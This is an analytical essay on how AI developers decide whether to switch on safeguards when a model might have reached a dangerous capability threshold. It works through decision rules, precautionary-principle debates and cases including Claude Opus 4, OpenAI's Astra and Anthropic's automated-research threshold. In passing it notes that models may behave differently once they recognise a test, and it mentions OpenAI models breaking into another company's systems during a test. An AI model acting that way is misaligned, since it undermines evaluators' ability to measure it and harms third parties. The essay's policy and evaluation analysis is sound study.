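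Researchers are trying to make the estimates less arbitrary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then how much AI would change factors such as the number of attacks and their chance of success. It combines these factors in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each depends on the others, and samples from it repeatedly to get a range for the total. This at least shows which assumptions most affect the result. Biological attacks are much rarer than cybercrime, so a similar estimate for them would have less data to start from.

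The method can still help when the inputs are rough. If L for Model M could be anything from $500 million to $20 billion, the cut-off lies between 0.1% and 4%. A developer that puts p at 10% should switch on the filters anywhere in that range, so it doesn't need a more precise estimate of L.

A company can also calculate how large L must be to justify the filters. After the failed test, with p at 2.2%, the filters are worth $20 million if L is more than about $920 million. A safety committee may find it easier to judge whether the expected loss is above that figure than to estimate it from scratch. Similarly, if a company refuses to spend $20 million until a dangerous capability is more likely than not, it is acting as if the filters would avert a loss of no more than $40 million, and it should be willing to defend that number in public.

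The starting probability is harder to handle this way. Suppose the developer's 10% came from a record of 20 comparable models, two of which were over the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of such models over the threshold runs from about 1% to 32%. With that range as the starting probability, the chance that Model M is over the threshold after failing its test runs from about 0.25% to 8.5%. The 1% cut-off is inside that range, so the calculation no longer settles whether the filters should go on.

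## When no single probability can be defended

The range of 0.25% to 8.5% for Model M accounted only for the uncertainty from having few comparable models. The developer may also doubt its test. If models over the threshold would fail the test 40% of the time instead of 16%, the top of the range rises to about 19%. If they would fail it only 7% of the time, the bottom falls to about 0.1%. A safety committee might reasonably put the probability between 0.1% and 20% and refuse to be more precise. Its members would then face strict uncertainty, because they agree about what they fear but can't defend a single probability for it.

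### Why the range is often wide

Test results usually show the least a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Refusals can lower scores further. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. But it refused many questions, and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as correct. Its real ability is probably somewhere between the two figures, so the test doesn't show whether Astra reached the warning line.

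Some tests can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones because almost every new model passes them. Claude Opus 4 beat the human experts' average of 22% on a set of virology questions, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated.

A high score can also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score.

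Models may also perform differently if they recognise a test.

More testing should narrow the range, but it may not do so in time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. The developer is therefore likely to have a wide range when it most needs a precise estimate.

### The worst case and the largest regret

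Model M's filters still cost $20 million and avert a loss of $2 billion if the model is over the threshold, so the probability cut-off is still 1%. The range from 0.1% to 20% includes it. The developer can nevertheless compare its options by looking at both ends of the range:

| | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 20% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $18 million |
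| Filters off | $2 million | $400 million | $400 million | $380 million |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer assumes for each option the probability that makes it most expensive, then picks the cheaper option. The developer therefore switches the filters on, since under these assumptions that costs $20 million, compared with $400 million for leaving them off.

Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the best one at the same probability. If the probability is 0.1%, a developer that switches the filters on spends $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so its regret is $18 million. If the probability is 20%, a developer that leaves them off has a regret of $380 million. Under the regret rule, the developer picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it again switches the filters on.

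With only two options like these, both rules reduce to a simple test. Let the range run from a to b, with the cut-off C/L somewhere inside it. The worst-case rule favours the filters whenever b is above C/L. The largest regret is C − aL with the filters on and bL − C with them off, so the regret rule favours the filters when:

> (a + b)/2 is greater than C/L.

The regret rule compares the midpoint of the range with the cut-off. Model M's midpoint is about 10%, ten times the cut-off.

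A Bayesian could object that the regret rule just treats the midpoint of the range, 10%, as the developer's probability. The rule does lead to the same action here, although the developer needn't believe that 10% is right. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might prefer the geometric mean of the two ends, which is only 1.4%. That is still above the cut-off, so either figure supports using the filters.

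The rules can give different answers when the range is narrower. If it ran from 0.1% to 1.5%, leaving the filters off could cost $30 million, so the worst-case rule would favour switching them on. The regret rule would favour leaving them off, because the largest regret would be $10 million with them off and $18 million with them on. The worst-case rule ignores how likely the safeguards are to be unnecessary, but this defect is minor here because neither mistake would cost more than $18 million.

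Both rules depend heavily on the top of the range. If the committee lowered it from 20% to 0.9%, it would not choose the filters under either rule. A company that wants to release without them therefore has a motive to argue for a lower figure, so outsiders need to see its reasons for the figure.

### A limit on "cannot rule out"

Suppose the developer gives no range and says only that it cannot rule out that Model M is over the threshold. Taken literally, that statement allows any probability from 0% to 100%. With the filters off, the worst case is then $2 billion and the largest regret is $1.98 billion. With the filters on, both are $20 million.

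Nothing in this calculation depends on Model M's test results, so it would justify the same filters for a spam classifier from 2010. It would also justify much more expensive safeguards, because the worst-case rule supports any that cost less than $2 billion and the regret rule any that cost less than $1 billion. Both rules would therefore require the developer to delay every release, at a cost of $400 million each time. A rule that ignores probabilities altogether and considers only the worst outcome would have the same effect.

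A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability needs a limit on which probabilities it takes seriously. The natural limit is the highest probability that someone can defend from the evidence. That probability is close to zero for a spam filter, given what is generally known about spam filters, and about 20% for Model M, given the record of earlier models and the doubts about the test.

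With this limit, a developer can rule out the threshold for one purpose and not for another. It can rule out the threshold for the filters only if the highest defensible probability is below 1%. The cut-off for the delay is 20%, so ruling out the threshold for that purpose takes much less evidence.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental philosophers have spent decades arguing about how to limit precaution. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Neil Manson observed that the many versions of the principle share a structure with three parts. A harm condition describes the damage to guard against. A knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence linking an activity to that damage must be, and a remedy specifies what to do about it. Model M's developer could fill in the structure like this:

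> A developer should switch on the filters if the highest defensible probability that its model could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon is above 1%.

In a frontier safety framework, the capability threshold is the harm condition, the trigger standard is the knowledge condition, and the safeguards are the remedy. Two people can support the precautionary principle and still disagree about all three.

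Manson also showed that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough evidence to invoke the principle, the principle forbids the remedy it calls for, because that remedy might conceivably lead to a catastrophe too.

Worst-case reasoning needs limits even when the danger is more than a mere possibility. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job who could take a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so the worst-case rule favours keeping the bad job. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids such results by restricting the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of them from John Rawls:

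- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller fails the first two conditions, since crash rates are well documented and the new job is much better. Model M's filters come fairly close to meeting all four. The probability is unreliable, a biological attack would be unacceptable, and the test results give the developer some reason to take the danger seriously. The second condition is the hardest to judge because it depends on what users lose. Narrow filters preserve most of the model's value, whereas an indefinite delay removes it. Gardiner's conditions therefore support the filters much better than the delay.

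In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because precautions create dangers of their own. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but also delays drugs that would save lives. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A safety committee could make this mistake if it pictured the attacker vividly and forgot about the vaccine researcher. Sunstein does accept special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as long as people also weigh the downsides of those precautions.

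Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions should be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it. Sunstein's objection is strong against a vague version, where any imagined harm can count against the precaution. But once Model M's developer has specified the harm and knowledge conditions, critics of the filters have to meet them too. They would need evidence that blocking some biology questions has a defensible probability above 1% of leading to harm as bad as a biological attack. If they found such evidence, the developer would have to revise its rule, perhaps by demanding stronger evidence before acting.

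Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. The filters avert the same loss as the delay at a twentieth of the cost, so the developer should choose them.

Steel's reply works well for narrow safeguards, but less well for long pauses in development. Anthropic argues that a pause lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The resulting harm could also be catastrophic, and it is more than a mere possibility. Under Steel's consistency test, a company might therefore need much stronger evidence to justify a pause than to justify filters.

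### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic expected to face this decision before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for biological and similar weapons to need only ordinary safeguards, but the model had improved on some tests. The company then decided to release its next frontier model with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if it hadn't determined that they were needed. It wanted them ready before they might be required, and expected to need practice in refining them.

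The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

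Opus 4 raised the average score by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That caution was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reported a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the Opus 4 group and the internet-only group. Moving each average to the edge of its margin gives a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. These are extreme combinations, but they fall on opposite sides of both lines. The trial also measured only written plans, and every participant made at least one critical error.

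The other evidence was mixed:

- On two sets of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as evidence that a model was below the threshold and scores above 80% as evidence that it was above it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other.
- Deloitte's testers found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.
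- It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the warning line of 27. Two older Claude models had each managed 18, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.
- Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but its system card for the model listed ASL-3 under "safeguards required". The two statements are compatible because its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic hadn't shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

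Even under the "cannot rule out" standard, Anthropic did not strengthen safeguards in every case. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with ordinary safeguards, because that model had raised the average score by a factor of only 1.70 and done less well with the expert testers. For Opus 4, it ruled out the next higher threshold, which would have required even stronger safeguards. But both models were under the published line of 2.8, so the line alone can't explain why Anthropic treated them differently. Anthropic also relied on its judgement of how close to the line a model could come before it needed stronger safeguards.

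The safeguards included filters that checked requests and answers for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic expected the filters to use moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests.

Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The announcement set no deadline and named no test result that would settle the question. Because Anthropic said only that it "may" do this, it could also keep the protections even if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

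According to WDBO, Anthropic later said that older models such as Opus 4 had been well below the threshold for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. That doesn't show the precaution was needless, because the 2025 decision used a different threshold, which was about helping people with only basic technical training.

### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

OpenAI has used its High threshold in much the same way. It rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution, and fourteen months later it did the same for Astra. Astra passed the warning line on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. Astra scored well above the line on one of the other two tests (56% against 31%) and below it on the other (41% against 54%). OpenAI said that further laboratory trials might change the rating.

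The same system card states, without qualification, that OpenAI determined Astra reaches the High level in biology. A reader who saw only that summary would mistake a precaution for a finding. The long run of precautionary ratings suggests that a provisional rating can last several model generations if nobody runs the trials that would settle it.

### Astra

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

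OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the finding on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety groups test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told the White House it would delay the release.

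OpenAI took a middle course, stopping the work it considered inadequately protected and letting the rest continue. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but has no equivalent requirement for a model that might be Critical. The partial stop fits the calculation for Model M, in which less burdensome safeguards need less evidence than a full stop.

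Some people understood OpenAI's finding to be firmer than it was. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined Astra presented a "Critical" risk. OpenAI's post that day said only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

OpenAI made its determination on 1 September, after gathering more evidence. Because Astra might have memorized the flaws in ExploitBench, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All 20 became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

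OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that the browser version they had used lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI cited the evidence as a whole, but these results probably mattered most because they come closest to what the threshold describes.

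An outside test was less conclusive. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, had Astra attempt 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams tested different targets, so this doesn't contradict the browser result, but it makes the case that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems less clear than it might seem from a perfect ExploitBench score.

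OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a determination. It could move that quickly partly because cybersecurity experts can safely attack real software in a laboratory. Anthropic had no comparable way to find out whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone build a biological weapon, so it had to rely on written plans and other stand-ins. A rule for provisional safeguards should allow for this difference, because a deadline that suits cybersecurity may be too short for biology.

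OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring had to catch the requests it didn't refuse.

The safeguards also restricted legitimate users. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might mistakenly interrupt other users' work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

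### What the Astra finding caused

In the weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI had also been dealing with the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. The company tightened its controls after both events, and some accounts run the two together. Its own posts make it possible to separate most of the steps:

| Step | Event that OpenAI linked it to |
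|---|---|
| Stopped research models from running code or using internet-connected tools, then restored access gradually | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident in the September post; both events in the August post |
| Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements | Astra finding |
| Extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, beyond training and tests | Astra finding |
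| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both events, as part of a wider slowdown |
| Restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at release | Astra finding |

The two-week pause is the hardest to attribute to a cause. On 18 August, OpenAI described it as part of a slowdown prompted by both events and by rapid progress in its research. On 1 September, the company said more specifically that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. Fortune reported the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that seems to describe the whole package.

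The distinction affects how burdensome it looks to act on "cannot rule out". OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related projects were still paused on 18 August. But OpenAI would have had to secure its research systems after the break-in even if Astra had been harmless. The burden from the Astra finding itself is mainly the paused Astra work, the extra monitoring, the limits on users and any delay to the release, which can't have exceeded the 27 days between the announcement and the release.

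## When people disagree about what the threshold is

More testing settled Astra's status in 25 days, but it can't resolve a dispute about the threshold when committee members already agree on what a model can do. If a large trial found that 45% of novices succeed with Model M and 25% succeed without it, the committee could still disagree about whether the model "significantly helps" novices.

### Vague words, rival definitions and disputed harms

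A word is vague if it has clear cases and borderline cases but no sharp line between them. Raising novices' success rate from 25% to 90% is clearly significant help and raising it to 25.1% clearly isn't, but nobody can name the exact percentage at which the help becomes significant. The traditional example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

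People can also define the same threshold by different measures, each fairly exact. One assessor counts how many more novices succeed, another how much sooner they finish, and another whether they still need an expert's advice. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the rest. The assessors can't compromise on a number in the middle, because they aren't using the same scale.

Some disagreements are about which harms should count. Model M's threshold mentions a known biological weapon, and the committee may not agree on whether that includes a crop disease that could cause a famine. Developers also differ over whole categories of danger. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August 2026 risk report. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd, although he understood the argument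 that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. Tests can show how much damage a model could do, but someone has to decide how much damage is enough to meet a threshold.

### Admissible readings

The philosopher Kit Fine worked out supervaluationism, a leading account of vagueness, in a 1975 paper. It works by considering all the admissible ways of making a vague word exact. A reading of a threshold is admissible if the threshold's wording and purpose allow it. "Any measurable improvement" is not an admissible reading of "significantly help", because it ignores "significantly". "Every novice succeeds" isn't admissible either, because a single successful attacker could cause the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent.

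On Fine's account, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible reading and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. Suppose the committee finds five admissible readings and applies each to the result of the large trial:

| "Significantly help" means that, with the model, | Model M |
|---|---|
| at least 10 percentage points more novices succeed | Met |
| at least 20 percentage points more novices succeed | Met |
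| at least 30 percentage points more novices succeed | Not met |
| at least twice as many novices succeed | Not met (1.8 times) |
| at least half of novices succeed | Not met (45%) |

"Model M has reached the threshold" is then neither true nor false until someone makes the wording more exact.

Two readings out of five does not amount to a 40% chance that Model M has reached the threshold. The committee knows how the model does on every reading, so the 40% is not the probability of any unknown fact. The fraction also depends on how someone drew up the list. Adding "at least 15 points" would make it three out of six, or 50%, while adding "at least 40 points" instead would make it two out of six, or 33%. If the committee compared any of these figures with its 1% cut-off, its decision would depend on which readings someone happened to list.

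A 40% chance would make sense as a forecast of how the company's chief executive will interpret the policy. But the way to improve that forecast is to ask the chief executive, not to run another trial.

Some philosophers reject Fine's account, including Timothy Williamson, who argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries but we can't know where they are. On his view, someone could be 40% confident that Model M is past the boundary of "significantly". But his view doesn't support more testing, because further trials of the model wouldn't show where the word's boundary lies. A company, unlike ordinary speakers, can replace the word with a number, because it wrote the policy.

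A more practical difficulty is that "admissible" is vague too. The committee might argue over whether an increase of 5 points could ever count as significant. This is tolerable if the committee publishes its list of admissible readings, because critics can then object to a particular reading and give their reasons.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since it rewrote its framework in February 2026. It first said that it would treat the threshold as reached if a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers soon pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models' overall capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity.

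Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much work, but models improve only 30% faster because experiments have to wait for the same computers. The threshold would be met if it refers to researchers' productivity, but missed by a long way if it refers to how fast models improve.

In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities. A footnote explains that if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. Version 3.1 added that models also meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

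Anthropic told readers that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy. It wrote the same in the policy's changelog, but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to make it fit the original intent better. Choosing the reading that a company had always intended clarifies its policy, but is still a change for anyone who had relied on the other reading.

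The April wording compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. This raised a new problem, because progress could be double the expected rate without being any faster than before. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, and a shortage of computers would have cut that to 5 this year, but AI tools made up the difference and the models gained 10 again.

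Anthropic decided in version 3.4, in July, that this should not count. It reasoned that steady progress could be a good argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Progress now also has to be double the fastest rate the company had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In the example, that means 20 points. Anthropic also tightened April's requirement that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", so that this now has to seem likely.

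Anthropic writes in the changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", that is, to turn into something Anthropic could check.

People who applied the July wording that autumn still reached different conclusions. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to a news story on Webull. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR then studied the company's research with access to confidential data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October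 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the confidential version. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

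Much of this disagreement is about evidence. The range from 1.3 to 3 includes 2, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". But some of the disagreement depends on the threshold's wording. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling. If the policy had said only "observe", the reason Anthropic gave in November would not have been enough.

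The doubling must also be "substantially attributable" to automation. Suppose progress has doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase. That would be enough if "substantially" means "mostly" but not if it means "almost entirely", and measuring AI's share perfectly wouldn't settle which meaning is right.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic found that its own staff interpreted a threshold differently. This happened in February 2026, when the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of a junior researcher. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

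The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold "as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that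 fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Asking people what they meant is a good way to deal with ambiguity, but Anthropic asked only the people whose answers suggested more danger. Some of the other eleven might have pictured a harder threshold, such as a model that never needs supervision, and might also have changed their answers if asked. METR also thought employees could feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

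METR's more serious objection was that the lowest option, "<50%", was too broad. All 16 employees could have ticked it while putting the chance at 40%. If safeguards are worth using when the chance is above 1%, or even above 20%, a developer can't conclude from that answer that they are unnecessary. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the introduction that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge the model's limits accurately anyway, partly because of the results of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

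Even a perfect survey would have covered only part of the danger. By the time the risk report came out, Anthropic had replaced the junior-researcher threshold with one that also covered dramatic acceleration. METR pointed out that if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. Ruling out full automation therefore may not have been enough to call the risk low.

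METR said that with only the report to go on, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had done so. This kind of evidence depends less on the threshold's exact wording, since a model that is far from automating a field falls short on most readings. But the months of public use came after Anthropic made its determination, so they support the conclusion but don't show that the survey was an adequate basis for it.

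### The threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old version applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that such weapons now require. To meet it, a model must enable a well-funded team to do everything from design to release without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, as the team would otherwise have to. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

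The change makes the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model that saves a team a year of work could count as significant help under the old wording, but it doesn't meet the new wording if the team still needs the specialist. But the new wording covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage "far beyond" it. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would therefore reach the new threshold but not the old one.

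Anthropic also set a fixed baseline. It gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would "otherwise" have had. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the one before and find that none added much, even if together they had replaced the specialist entirely.

### Choosing what to do without agreement

The most obvious remedy is to fix one reading in advance. Model M's developer could announce before the trial that "significantly help" means an increase of at least 20 percentage points, and outsiders could check whether it kept to that. But the chosen measure may turn out to be a poor guide to the harm, or less exact than it looks, like Anthropic's two years of progress in one. A developer can find some of these problems early by publishing invented results and saying which would cross the threshold. Anthropic could have used the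 computer shortage case this way in February.

If people can't agree on a reading, the developer could act when the model meets any admissible one. Model M meets two of the five, so the developer would turn on the filters. This removes the temptation to pick the most convenient reading, but it also means that meeting the least demanding reading is always enough to trigger action. That is tolerable for safeguards that impose little burden. For a burdensome delay, the developer might reasonably require that the model meet all five readings, or at least those that best fit the threshold's purpose.

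The committee may not need to settle the meaning at all, because multicriteria mapping can show whether the disagreement affects the decision. The table applies the idea to Model M's small trial. It shows how likely it is that the true increase is large enough on three of the readings, according to the two assessors from before, one who started with no view and one who expected little effect:

| Required increase | No initial view | Expected little effect |
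|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75% | 33% |
| 20 points | 50% | 5% |
| 30 points | 25% | 0.2% |

The figures differ along each row because of strict uncertainty and down each column because of ambiguity. With a cut-off of 1%, five of the six are high enough to justify the filters. The first assessor can ignore the argument about the word "significantly", because the filters should go on under every reading. The second assessor needs to settle it, because her figure under the strictest reading is too low to justify them. She should also check whether a model that passed the strictest test would do more harm, since that would lower the cut-off.

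The same method works when people disagree about which harms count. One member might score the filters by lives saved and another by how much they hinder vaccine research. If both rank narrow filters above a long delay, they can recommend the filters without agreeing on why.

Whatever the committee decides, it can publish the dissent. Anthropic's readers would have learned more from "fifteen below 50%, one unclear" than from "none". The original answers, with each person's interpretation of the question, would have been more useful still. Employees may be cautious about dissenting if they will be named, but a company can report each interpretation and how many people held it without naming anyone.

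A developer could also let an outsider interpret the threshold. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and an independent interpreter could do the same with a safety policy. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and outside reviewers can't overrule that reading. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. An outsider with the final say would need enough access to understand the research, and might still read the policy in a way the developer never intended.

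### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

There is a good case for letting developers revise their definitions. They write thresholds for abilities that no model has yet, so they are bound to get some wrong. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described called for stronger safeguards. Reaching that level would now prompt more testing instead. Anthropic also publishes its old policies and marks what has changed, so outsiders can compare the wording line by line.

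The worry is that a company learns most about a threshold's flaws when its models are close to reaching it, which is also when it has most to gain from moving it. Anthropic chose a reading of the acceleration part of its automated-research threshold in April and added a baseline in July, and both decisions made that part harder to meet. A higher threshold also postpones the point at which Anthropic's promise to delay development could apply. The threshold is meant to match the company's definition of a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

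The record so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. In August, it thought its research was not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, so it would probably have given the same answer under the April wording. In November, it said it had met the harder version. Still, outsiders have to take the August estimate largely on trust, because Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative.

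A developer could make such changes easier to trust by assessing its next model against both the old and new thresholds. If the model is below both, the revision made no difference to that decision. If it is above the old threshold but below the new one, the developer would have to explain publicly why the old threshold was wrong, and it could keep the safeguards on until someone outside the company had examined the explanation. Anthropic's current procedure is weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to say how its existing models would have fared under the old one.

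## When the danger was not on the list

A developer can only ask whether a model has plausibly reached a threshold if somebody has described the capability. For Model M, somebody had described a novice making a known weapon, so testers could choose a task, and a committee could argue about the word "help" and compare a probability with the cut-off. Without a written threshold, the developer has no basis for choosing a test, no wording to interpret and no loss to include in the calculation.

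No test result could count against the claim that Model M has plausibly reached some dangerous threshold nobody has thought of yet, and the claim would apply just as well to every other model. It also wouldn't help the developer choose safeguards, since a biology filter does nothing about a danger unrelated to biology. The developer needs practices that would help with almost any danger, mostly by revealing it sooner or making the damage easier to undo.

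### The ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines how governments and companies handled fourteen hazards. Joe Farman, who helped discover the damage to the ozone layer, wrote the chapter on the chemicals that caused it.

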